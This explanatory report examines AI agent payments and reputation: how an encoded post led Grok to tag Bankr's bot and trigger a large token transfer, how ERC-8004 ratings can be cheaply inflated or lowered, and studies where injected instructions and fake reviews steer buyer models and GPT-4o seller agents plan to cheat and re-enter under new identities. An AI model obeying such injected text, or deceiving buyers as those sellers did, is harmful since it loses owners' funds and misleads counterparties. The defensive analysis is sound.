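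| Grok decodes the attacker's post | Screen the decoded text for payment instructions | Only if the filter recognised this one |
| Grok's reply tags @bankrbot | Keep Grok from posting commands to other bots | Yes, if it applied to decoded text as well |
| Bankr accepts the reply as a command | Ignore replies from Grok's account | Yes |
| Bankr sends the tokens | Cap the amount, restrict recipients or ask a person to confirm | Yes, if the cap was low enough, the attacker's address was not approved or the person refused |

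The most reliable single check was the block on Grok's replies. Bankr had already written it for the same wallet after a similar loss, and it would have worked regardless of what the NFT did. But the block covers only one account. Another chatbot with an X account and a Bankr wallet would be open to the same trick until someone added it to the block list.

Checks on the payment itself cover more cases, because they don't depend on where the command came from or how the attacker disguised it. CryptoSlate recommends that code outside the language model decide whether the recipient, token, amount and timing are acceptable, so the model can only propose a transfer. Mehta reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would still stop an action if the agent's reasoning were completely compromised. Had Bankr required a person to approve large transfers, the attacker would have needed to deceive that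 person too, though it is hard to say who that would have been in Grok's case.

Filtering the text is less dependable. Mehta points out that attackers can choose from endless encodings, and that refusing to decode any of them would make a chatbot worse. Bankr's documentation of June 2026 describes a security layer that screens every transaction for prompt injection and unusual patterns before it is signed. Either that layer was running on 4 May and let through a transfer worth well over $100,000 to an outside address, or Bankr added it later and it has no known record against this kind of attack.

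Requiring consent for the NFT would have been worthwhile in general, but it is the check whose effect on this theft is hardest to predict. The theft might have happened even without the membership, but not without Bankr obeying Grok's post.

### Bankr's controls after the theft

Bankr put back a stricter block on Grok's account. 0xDeployer also pointed people who run agent wallets to three optional controls:

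- a list of approved internet addresses for each API key (the credential with which a program sends commands to Bankr);
- API keys with restricted permissions;
- a switch, for each account, that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X.

BeInCrypto describes these controls as new, while CryptoSlate reports that 0xDeployer said they were already available. The difference matters for judging Bankr's response, because pointing to an existing switch does not protect an account whose operator never used it. Only the switch for X replies would have blocked this attack, because the command arrived in a public post, where restrictions on API keys would not have applied.

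By August 2026 Bankr offered broader protection. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* describes wallet-level controls that apply however a command arrives:

| Control | Default setting |
|---|---|
| Pause on all outgoing transactions | Off |
| Daily spending limit | $500 in any 24 hours |
| Limit for a single transaction | $500 |
| List of permitted recipients, with a waiting period | Off |
| Block on arbitrary contract calls | Off |

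Individual API keys have further settings, including a read-only mode that removes every tool for trading or sending funds. A transaction must satisfy both sets of controls. Bankr also advises customers to give an agent its own account and wallet, separate from their personal funds.

The default limits are the most relevant change for a wallet like Grok's, because they protect an owner who never opens the settings page. A transfer of $174,570 is almost 350 times the single-transaction limit. An attacker who stayed within the daily limit would need 350 days to take that much, which leaves plenty of time for somebody to notice. The list of permitted recipients could stop even the first $500, but an owner has to turn it on.

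It is unclear when Bankr introduced the dollar limits. CryptoSlate's description of the company's access controls in May includes read-only mode and recipient lists but no dollar limits. If the limits had already existed with these defaults, they should have blocked the transfer, so either they came later or they did not apply to Grok's wallet.

### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, about two weeks after the DRB transfer, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. It suspended swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to reimburse all losses, as Bitcoinist (2026) reported.

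Yu Xian, a co-founder of SlowMist, suggested on 20 May that the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. The Merkle (2026) based its account on his post and described encoded instructions much like those of 4 May. However, the post, which The Merkle reproduces, cites a reply from @bankrbot. The Bankr agent answers users through that account, so the reply may have been automatic and may have confused the two incidents.

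Other details suggest that someone stole the wallets' keys. Austen Allred, a technology entrepreneur who lost ether from one of the wallets, said he saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told affected users to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. This would help if someone had copied the keys, but new keys would do little if the attacker could still trick Bankr's agent into making transfers. Neither explanation had been confirmed when these reports appeared.

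The loss figures also conflict. The Cryptonomist's *Bankr wallet exploit hits 14 wallets* (2026) puts the total at $150,000, but Bitcoinist reports that some users said they had lost as much as that from a single wallet. The Merkle estimates losses of at least $170,000. Yu identified three addresses linked to the attacker holding a total of $440,000, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

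None of these reports mentions a membership token, a score or any other record that widened the wallets' permissions. If the attacker had the keys, they needed no such record, because they could sign transfers without going through Bankr's agent. The breach therefore counts as an ordinary wallet theft, or possibly a prompt injection, and is not evidence that derived entitlements caused a second loss at Bankr.

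## How agent reputation scores are written and what it costs to move them

A membership token can change an agent's permissions in one step. A reputation score combines many people's ratings, but on the main public registry for agents, a single rating from an outsider, costing a few cents or less, is often enough to carry an agent past a threshold.

That registry is part of ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for listing and rating agents, which went live on 29 January 2026. Singh (2026) reports in *What is ERC-8004?* that the standard's Identity and Reputation Registries now run on more than twenty networks. Developers are still reworking the Validation Registry, which is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. The standard itself therefore offers only feedback as evidence of an agent's quality.

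### What a feedback record holds

A feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a value and up to two tags describing what the value measures. The contract stores the value as a whole number with a count of decimal places, so 9977 with two decimals means 99.77. The reviewer can attach a link to a longer file, which may identify the task or include proof of payment, but neither the link nor these details are required.

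Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that the contract takes the reviewer's address from the transaction, so nobody can post a rating in the name of a wallet they don't control. Only the address that posted a rating can revoke it, and the revoked record stays visible. Anyone can reply to a rating.

The contract calculates an agent's score on request and does not store an overall one. A reader gives it a list of reviewers and, optionally, a tag, and it returns the average of the matching ratings, leaving out any that the reviewer has revoked. If three reviewers have rated an agent 100, 100 and 40, a reader who lists all three gets a score of 80, and a reader who lists only the third gets 40.

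Tags matter because the values have no common scale. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists the usual conventions, which the contract does not enforce: "starred" is a quality rating from 0 to 100, "reachable" is 1 for yes and 0 for no, "responseTime" is in milliseconds, and "revenues" may be in dollars.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. Ratings used different scales even under the same tag. Half of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" were 4 or lower, but others went up to 100, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, all 957 records tagged "miner-vouch" had the value 1, apparently meaning yes. If a reader averages all tags together, that endorsement lowers the score of an agent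 with good quality ratings.

### Who may write a rating

In the August 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues, agents and their customers had to register. When an agent accepted a task, it authorised the customer to give feedback afterwards. The registry recorded only the authorisation, and the customer published the rating in a file elsewhere.

In the forum thread on the proposal, De Rossi and colleagues said that people would decide whether to trust an agent by combining several ratings and weighting them by reviewer, which is hard to do on a blockchain. Keeping ratings off the blockchain also saved reviewers a transaction for each one. De Rossi and colleagues explained that an agent could not withdraw an authorisation because it would otherwise have an incentive to do so after every bad review.

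A later draft, published by Ethereum, moved the ratings onto the blockchain and limited them to between 0 and 100. Reviewers no longer had to register, which would let applications cover the cost of their users' feedback, according to the draft. But reviewers needed an authorisation signed by the agent's owner or operator, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of ratings. According to the draft, this "only partially mitigates spam", because it did not prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many accounts and presents them as independent. For example, an owner could sign authorisations for a hundred of their own wallets.

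The January 2026 version dropped the authorisation and replaced the 0–100 score with a number that can be negative or very large, as ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* shows. The wider range allows for measurements such as trading losses and revenue. A participant in the forum discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' proposal had asked for the authorisation to be removed, arguing that it did not solve the Sybil problem and "merely inhibits feedback". De Rossi and colleagues had already conceded the first point in their draft, but it is unclear whether the suggestion persuaded them.

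| Version | Who could rate an agent | What the rule prevented | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 draft | Registered customers the agent had authorised | Ratings from strangers, and withdrawal of permission after a bad review | Authorising accounts secretly run by the owner |
| Later draft | Any address with a signed authorisation | Ratings from strangers, and values outside 0–100 | The same, without registering the accounts |
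| Deployed contract | Any address except the agent's owner and operators | Ratings from the agent's own registered addresses | Ratings from strangers, and from the owner's other wallets |

When reviews needed authorisation, the agent and its owner had some control over who could review it. The agent could turn down customers who seemed likely to complain, and the owner could inflate its score, but strangers could not affect its record. Under the deployed rule, anyone who pays the transaction fee can write to the record. If a wallet platform raises an agent's spending limit when its score reaches 90, the owner cannot refuse good ratings that would trigger the increase.

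The ban on rating one's own agent applies only to particular addresses, so an owner can put a little money into a new wallet and rate the agent from there.

### How many ratings it takes

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants the mean to reach a target τ by adding one rating, x. The existing ratings add up to nm, so the new mean is

(nm + x) / (n + 1).

Setting this equal to τ and solving for x gives

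x = (n + 1)τ − nm.

If an agent has 20 ratings averaging 80, an attacker can raise the average to 90 with a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. The contract would accept that rating because it allows whole numbers up to 10³⁸ in either direction. More honest ratings offer little protection, because the attacker can post a more extreme number. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

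The same thing can happen without an attacker. If somebody truthfully reports that the agent in the example has earned $290, a reader who averages all the tags will see its score rise from 80 to 90. Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 on Base, and 730 of them were revenue figures.

A reader can prevent these jumps by selecting a single tag and ignoring or limiting values outside the expected range. If the highest permitted rating is v_max, an attacker who adds k top ratings changes the mean to

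(nm + k·v_max) / (n + k).

For this to be at least τ, nm + k·v_max must be at least nτ + kτ. Collecting the terms in k gives k(v_max − τ) ≥ n(τ − m), so the smallest number that works is

k = ⌈n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In the example, k = 20 × 10 / 10 = 20. The attacker now needs as many ratings as the agent already has.

The cap gives much less protection against attempts to lower a score. If the lowest permitted rating is 0, bringing the mean of n ratings down from m to τ takes n(m − τ)/τ ratings of zero. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 95 falls below 90 after two zeros, whereas an agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 needs ten perfect ratings to reach 90. When the threshold is high, it therefore takes fewer ratings to remove a competitor's privileges than to gain the same privileges for another agent.

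### What a median changes

The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of ratings. An extreme rating counts no more than any other rating on the same side of the middle. An attacker has to control about half of the ratings to push the median arbitrarily far, but reaching a nearby threshold can be much easier. The two agents below each have 20 ratings, with a mean and median of 80.

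| Existing ratings | Median after one rating of 290 | Ratings of 100 needed for a mean of 90 | Ratings of 100 needed for a median of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten 70s and ten 90s | 90 | 20 | 1 |

When every existing rating is 80, the single rating of 290 does not change the median. Seven perfect ratings would raise the mean to 85, but it would take 20 to raise the median that far. If the existing ratings are split evenly between 70 and 90, however, one more high rating raises the median to 90. The median is therefore a good defence against absurd values, but a threshold that falls inside a gap in the honest ratings may still be easy to cross.

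A median also offers little protection to an agent with only one or two ratings. If the only rating is 80, one new rating of 100 brings both the mean and the median to 90.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed mean and limiting both the permitted values and each reviewer's influence. On Base, they found a reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. If a reader counts each reviewer only once, an attacker needs a separate wallet for every extra rating. This adds some work but little cost, because creating a wallet is free and each one needs only enough money for the fee.

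### Ratings on three blockchains

Xiong and colleagues calculated the cost of raising agents' scores to 90, using tags whose ratings appeared to run from 0 to 100. With values capped at 100, the median agent on each chain needed only one more top rating, so raising its score cost the fee for one rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer top ratings to reach 90, and over 60% needed five or fewer to reach 95.

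| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged because of shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
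| Median cost of reaching a score of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

These costs are low partly because the agents have few ratings. The average rated agent had 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. A longer record raises the cost, though not by much. At the median fees, the 20 ratings in the worked example would cost about 5 cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. If values had to stay between 0 and 100, bringing the agent with 1,552 ratings below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero and cost 46 cents at Base's median fee.

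Xiong and colleagues estimated how much money agents on Base had received through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was 70 cents, or 259 times the median cost of the attack, and the mean was $16.74. Some rated agents therefore handle real money, but these totals don't measure an attacker's profit, because a false rating doesn't transfer an agent's past earnings to anyone.

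The researchers searched the files attached to feedback records for evidence of real interactions. They counted a payment reference, or the name of a task or tool the reviewer had used, as evidence. Payment references appeared in at most 0.6% of records on any chain, and task links in at most 1.2%. The researchers checked only whether this evidence was declared, so some references could be false, and a record without one could still describe a real interaction.

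They therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had done so during the study period, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. During that period, the other reviewers cannot have made x402 payments in USDC to the agents they rated. They may have paid in another way, used a free service or tested whether an agent was online, so the check does not show that their feedback was invented.

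Even a genuine payment reference may not identify the agent that was paid. Of 669 records on Base with an x402 reference, 668 pointed to payments into one shared escrow contract, which holds customers' money until a job is finished. The payment into escrow does not show which job it is for, and the money may eventually go to a different address from the one in the agent's registry entry.

### What shared funding can show

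A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay a fee, so somebody has to send it money. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers that one party might control:

1. They identified the account that first funded each reviewer.
2. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same account. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belonged to the same group.
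3. They linked groups across the three blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.
4. They left out funders that were smart contracts, because many unrelated people may receive money through the same contract.

The researchers then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated the scores. This left 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base with no ratings, along with 3,356 of 4,310 on BSC and 247 of 1,559 on Ethereum.

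Some of the groups look strongly coordinated. On Ethereum, one account funded nine reviewers who wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 88.9% of those ratings were 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. At the median fee, all 800 ratings would have cost about $2.

The rule for the headline figures would not have linked the wallets in the Base example, because a contract had funded them. The researchers found the operator in a separate analysis of reviewers' behaviour, and only by tracing the transactions behind the contract. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by sending money through contracts or using several unconnected sources.

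The method may also flag reviewers who have nothing to do with each other. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay out withdrawals to thousands of customers from the same ordinary wallet, so two strangers who bought their first ether from one exchange could have the same first funder. The researchers excluded contracts but do not mention excluding exchanges. A platform that gives each new user a few cents for fees would cause the same problem. No one can tell how many of the flagged reviewers were independent without knowing who owned the largest funding accounts.

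Coordinated ratings can also be honest. SATI's guide encourages infrastructure companies to test agents regularly and publish the results as feedback. If a company did this from 20 wallets, it would produce many similar ratings funded by one source, as a Sybil attacker would. The ratings could still be accurate, but a reader should count them as one opinion.

The purpose of the largest group of reviewers on BSC is unclear. One account had funded all 20 of them, and they wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that chain. Nearly three-quarters of their ratings were exactly 70, and they posted up to 6,295 in 24 hours, so the ratings were almost certainly automated. But ratings of 70 are a poor way to get an agent past a threshold of 90. The group may have been a test, an attempt to make the registry look busy, or a scoring service whose ratings carried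 little information.

Flagged ratings also had mixed effects on agents that kept some ratings. On Ethereum, they had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, as one would expect from paid or fake praise, but they had lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 on Base. Some of these differences may come from mixing tags with different scales, and the BSC figure covers only 154 agents. Still, the results do not suggest that everyone in the flagged groups was trying to inflate scores.

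Shared funding is therefore a good reason not to count reviewers as independent, but weak evidence that any particular reviewer is dishonest. Xiong and colleagues propose that the standard include a filter that limits the influence of each funding group and stops an owner's group from rating the owner's agent. But if the filter treated an exchange's customers as one group, genuine reviews would lose most of their weight.

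### Choosing which reviewers to count

In fairness to the standard, nobody should use an average of all the ratings. According to Ethereum's later draft, results without a reviewer filter are open to Sybil attacks, and services that judge the reviewers are expected to develop. The deployed averaging function will not run unless the reader supplies a list of reviewers, according to the documentation for De Rossi and colleagues' contracts. Singh similarly advises counting feedback that comes from known clients or has proof of payment.

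If a reader filters ratings and counts only those from three monitoring companies, a stranger's rating has no effect, however extreme. An attacker has to deceive or bribe one of those companies into posting a false rating, or steal its key and post one. The cost figures from Xiong and colleagues apply to readers who accept ratings from anyone. Their study does not establish how many relying parties do so or whether anyone has lost money as a result.

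The contract's averaging function requires a list of rater addresses, but the contract cannot make readers choose them carefully. Another function returns every address that has rated an agent, and a developer in a hurry can pass in that whole list without filtering anyone out.

A more basic problem is that a careful reader may find no feedback to count. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, studied Ethereum from the launch to 9 June 2026 and found that 95% of registered agents had never received feedback. Of the 1,652 that had, 1,473 had only one reviewer. Those agents have a score only if that reviewer is on the reader's list, and the score then reflects one person's opinion.

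OB-David also found that agents with more blockchain activity tended to have higher adjusted reputations, which is some evidence that the scores are not pure noise. But OB-David warns that the relationship is not strictly causal and suggests that busier agents may have more chances to receive feedback. An owner could also create both the activity and the ratings. The study covers only Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote a much smaller share of the feedback than on BSC or Base. OB-David doubts that Ethereum is the most representative chain because its fees are high.

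*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for combining an agent's records from different blockchains, notes that an agent on five chains has five separate reputations. If the scores mainly reflected the agent's quality, they should tend to agree. Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and only 0.14 among 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither result was statistically significant. Different tags and reviewers could explain part of the disagreement, and no one had verified the owners' claims that these were the same agents on both chains. Still, a relying party on one chain has little reason to assume that a high score on another means the same thing.

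Some services already calculate their own scores. Quicknode's explorer counts only ratings from 0 to 100 under approved tags, considers the number of different reviewers, and gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history. These rules would exclude the rating of 290 and make new wallets less useful to an attacker, although an attacker could prepare wallets months in advance.

The explorer also lowers an agent's reliability score when reviewers revoke a lot of the feedback they gave it. Only the reviewer can revoke a rating, so a stranger could apparently lower that score by posting ratings and then revoking them, paying two transaction fees each time.

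## What follows when agents choose and pay counterparties by reputation

When an agent buys from a stranger, the seller's reputation may decide whether the agent deals with it at all and how much the agent will pay. A purchase typically goes through six steps:

1. The agent searches a directory, which returns names and descriptions that the sellers wrote themselves.
2. The agent or the directory ranks the results, for instance by rating or number of customers.
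3. The agent asks some of the sellers for offers and accepts one.
4. It checks the price against the most it may pay that seller.
5. It pays. Under x402, the seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation.
6. It may leave a rating, which affects the ranking that later buyers see.

The score becomes authority at the third and fourth steps. Suppose an owner lets an agent pay up to $1 to any seller and up to $200 to a seller with a score of at least 90. A seller with a score of 85 can receive up to $1. If a false rating raises its score to 90, the seller can receive up to $200, although the owner has never heard of it. The owner approved the threshold, but whoever can write ratings decides which sellers meet it. The changed record belongs to the seller's account, so an owner who inspects only their own agent's wallet and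 permissions won't see the change. An overall spending limit would cap the loss, but it wouldn't affect who receives the money or protect documents the agent sends to the seller as part of the job.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes this use of scores openly, as an "active permissioning layer". In its example, a vault (a program that holds investors' money) accepts trading strategies only from agents with at least 7,000 points out of 10,000. An agent with n perfect ratings on c blockchains and no penalties would score

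7,000 × (0.5 + 0.05 log₂ n) + 500c,

where the rating multiplier stops growing at 1,024 ratings and the bonus for extra chains stops at four. An agent on one chain needs 381 perfect ratings to reach the vault's threshold, but an agent on four chains needs only 20. (If the contract rounds logarithms down, the numbers are 512 and 32.) The bonus is meant to make scores harder to farm on one quiet chain. But if TAP's authorised reporters pass ratings on without filtering them, it makes the threshold much cheaper to reach, since a rating costs a few cents or less.

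### Four ways to abuse a score

If a directory ranks sellers by use, a seller can inflate its own score without writing any ratings. Suppose the leading seller has 400 customers. An attacker opens 401 wallets and uses each one to buy something for a cent from its own service. The attacker gets the cents back and pays only the fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of x402 payments, uses an average fee of 1.7 cents. At that rate, first place would cost about $7.

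An attacker can also use a few ratings of zero to push a rival's score from 92 to below the threshold of 90, so that the rival's large orders go elsewhere. The false ratings may come from real customers. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a set of tests for web agents, includes a case where text among a product's reviews leads a shopping agent to post a low rating with a false safety complaint. A filter that looks for newly created or jointly funded accounts would not catch this rating, because the account belongs to a genuine buyer.

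Some sellers behave well on small jobs and cheat on large ones. Suppose a seller completes 50 jobs at $1 each and receives 50 ratings of 100. It then accepts jobs at $200, takes the money and delivers nothing. After one rating of zero, its average is still 98, and after five it is 90.9. The sixth zero takes the average below 90, by which time the seller has collected $1,200. Weighting each rating by the size of the payment would reduce the average to 20 after the first theft, but the seller could still accept many large jobs at once, before any customer had time to complain.

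Finally, a seller can abandon a bad record by registering again. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), a simulated market for used cars, one dishonest principal runs several seller accounts. It retires an account when fewer than 30% of its recent votes are positive and opens another, which starts with a reputation of 80%. A buyer who sees only the score would prefer the new account to an honest seller with 75%. (An attacker may also buy an established identity together with its history.)

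AI sellers may plan such things without instructions to do so. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ran a simulated market in which GPT-4o agents played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about their plans:

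| Plan | Average share of sellers that showed it |
|---|---|
| Cheat shortly before leaving the market | 100% |
| Return under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Cheat early, before any ratings appear | 43.4% |
| Build a record on cheap sales and cheat on valuable ones | 23.2% |
| Exploit the delay before ratings appear | 16.2% |

The questions may have suggested some of these plans, and intending to steal is not the same as stealing. But the researchers also observed sellers listing counterfeit goods and re-entering the market. Human sellers do similar things. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay that found negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

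### Whether AI buyers fall for false claims

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants buy for customers from AI agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants certain items and amenities at the lowest price. The assistants search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

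To test manipulation, the researchers changed the description of one business. Some versions added fake credentials, such as awards and hygiene ratings. Others added invented reviews and customer numbers, frightening claims about competitors, or instructions aimed at the buyer's model. They then counted how many of a possible three payments went to the dishonest business.

| Buyer's model | Result |
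|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect from any tactic |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect from most tactics, though strong injected instructions worked to some extent on Gemini |
| GPT-4o | Vulnerable to several tactics, especially injected instructions |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Vulnerable to injected instructions, fake credentials and invented reviews |

Injected instructions often redirected every payment made by the more vulnerable models. The market had no rating system, so the false claims appeared in the sellers' own descriptions, and the experiment doesn't show how the same buyers would treat a high score from an outside registry. All of these models are more than a year old, but newer ones can still be misled. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that fabricated reviews could steer six models and four browser agents. Requiring independent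 support for certain claims cut the success rate from 68.4% to 3.6% against attackers who did not adapt.

In Bansal and colleagues' market, the order in which offers arrived mattered more than most of the false claims. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers more than the others, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A seller may therefore gain more from answering quickly than from earning or faking a good record. The order of search results had much less effect on the stronger models, but Qwen3-4B picked the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time. Returning 100 search results instead of three reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

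Karten and colleagues gave their buyers a reputation score. Twelve sellers, all run by Gemini 3 Flash, offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and a dishonest principal controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers. The buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. With three sellers, the principal took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, far less than its 75% share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the bad offers. They did so partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten a round to six, which also hurts honest sellers.

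The dishonest accounts' reputations fell to between 40% and 50% while honest sellers' stayed nearly perfect, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently. Instructions to compare price, claimed quality and reputation before buying reduced the dishonest share by roughly 30% when Gemini faced six dishonest accounts. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences between models mean little.

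### Why fake identities defeat some scores and not others

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) considered participants who know each other only through messages and have no central authority to certify identities. One participant can test whether two others are distinct by making both prove they have some resource, such as computing power. If an attacker has ten times the resources of the weakest participant the test must admit, it can pass as ten participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, it can reuse its resources and pass as any number. The test works only if participants have nearly equal resources and all take it at the same time, which is unrealistic on a large open network.

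Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, asked which scores could survive such an attacker. They represented a market as a network whose links show how much participants trust or have dealt with one another. They called a score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on the participants' names. An average of everyone's ratings and a count of customers are both symmetric. Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks if the attacker can create accounts, and links between them, for free.

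In a market of 100 accounts, an attacker can create another 100 and copy every link among the originals. Each real account then has a fake twin in an identical position, so a symmetric score must give both the same value. The best fake therefore scores as well as the best honest seller, whichever symmetric formula the designer chose.

If links cost money, copying the market may be too expensive. In Ramji and colleagues' data, an attacker would have to pay 12.8 million fees, or $217,539, to rank first by number of customers for each of 813 buyers. But a place in the top 25 would cost only $310, because most sellers had few customers.

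A reputation system can also calculate scores starting from one participant, such as the buyer. The attacker can copy the rest of the market but cannot create a link from the buyer, because only the buyer decides whom it trusts or pays. Suppose each link has a capacity, and a seller's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the buyer within those capacities. Every route to the attacker's accounts crosses a link from an honest participant to one of them. These links form a cut, and their total capacity limits the flow to all the attacker's accounts together, so adding fake accounts behind the cut does not raise the limit.

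The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot persuade honest participants to add capacity across the cut. It also covers only attempts to raise the attacker's own score. The attacker can still lower a rival's score if the buyer's only route to that rival runs through one of the attacker's accounts, by removing a link on that route.

*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a simpler check. An organiser chooses a gatekeeper and admits an agent only if a chain of endorsements, each at or above a minimum level, leads from the gatekeeper to that agent. The gatekeeper can also deny an agent, which blocks every chain that passes through that agent. A thousand fake agents that endorse one another can't get in unless somebody already connected to the gatekeeper by such a chain endorses one of them. But a single mistaken endorsement could let in any number of fakes until somebody notices, because the scheme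 doesn't limit how many agents can be admitted through one endorsement.

### Scores that attackers must pay for

Anduin, a system by Ramji and colleagues, scores sellers using payments instead of reviews. The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from 157 days in 2026. To rate an unfamiliar seller for a particular buyer, Anduin looks for other customers who have paid both that seller and a seller the buyer already uses.

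Suppose the buyer has spent $4 with a data service. One other customer has spent $8 there and $8 with the unfamiliar seller, and another has spent $1 with each. The strictest version of the score can never exceed what the buyer has spent, so it gives 4. A second version, which ranks sellers better, multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of shared customers, two, and gives 8. Under either version, an attacker's fake customers count only if they pay the data service. An attacker who spends m dollars on sellers the buyer already uses can't score more than m, however many wallets it splits the money between.

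The researchers tested the scores on 813 buyers who later tried a new seller and calculated how much an attacker would need to spend to rank first for all of them.

| Method | Correctly predicted the buyer's next new seller | Cost of ranking first for all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Count all customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count customers shared with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Add up what shared customers spent with the seller | 12.1% | $0.02 |
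| Anduin, strictest version | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, second version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The second version is almost as accurate as the best simple method and 23 times as expensive to attack. An attack would cost 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. Large buyers get less protection, because ranking first for the biggest one, which had spent $12,612, would cost an attacker only $291. The attacker also receives the services it pays for, so its net cost may be lower.

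The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service. A seller that does good work on small jobs before cheating on a large one breaks the second assumption, because its honest customers raise its score without it spending anything. Anduin also measures which sellers similar buyers use, which is not quite the same as whether those sellers do good work.

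### Stakes and escrow

A seller can instead put down a deposit that it loses if it is caught cheating. Lei and colleagues tested this in their simulated market by letting sellers back an advertised claim with a warrant, which required an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and the seller lost the deposit if the claim was false. An honest sale of a high-quality item earned the seller $4, while passing off a low-quality item as high-quality earned $6 before any lost deposit. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, cheating under a warrant earns 6 − 8q on average, so honest selling earns more once q exceeds one quarter.

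Over five runs of each market, warrants reduced average counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0. Sellers' profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and the benefit to buyers nearly doubled. The effect was less consistent when sellers could exchange messages and were under financial pressure. Counterfeit sales without warrants were then only 7.4 to 9.8, and warrants made little difference during a simulated price war (8.0 against 9.8). The design also assumes that a challenge always reveals the truth, which is plausible for a false claim about a car's mileage but much less so for a poor translation or bad investment advice.

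A seller's deposit must cover the money at risk across all its sales, not just one. If a seller with a $500 deposit takes $10 from each of 100 customers and disappears, it is still $500 ahead after losing the deposit. Separate escrow for each job avoids this problem but costs more. Ramji and colleagues report that evaluators who check work before releasing payment may set minimums such as $1, while the median x402 payment is one cent.

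### AgentValve

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply the cut argument to payments themselves. Their system treats trust as a limited amount of capacity on each link between two agents, and a contract on the blockchain keeps the accounts. It works as follows:

1. The people who set up the system choose some trusted accounts, called TrustRoots, and give them links with fixed capacities to other agents.
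2. A buyer who wants to pay a seller finds one or more paths of links between them. Software outside the blockchain does the searching, and nobody has to trust it because the contract checks the result.
3. If every link on the paths has enough room, the contract sends the payment and reserves the same amount of capacity on each link. Otherwise it refuses the payment.
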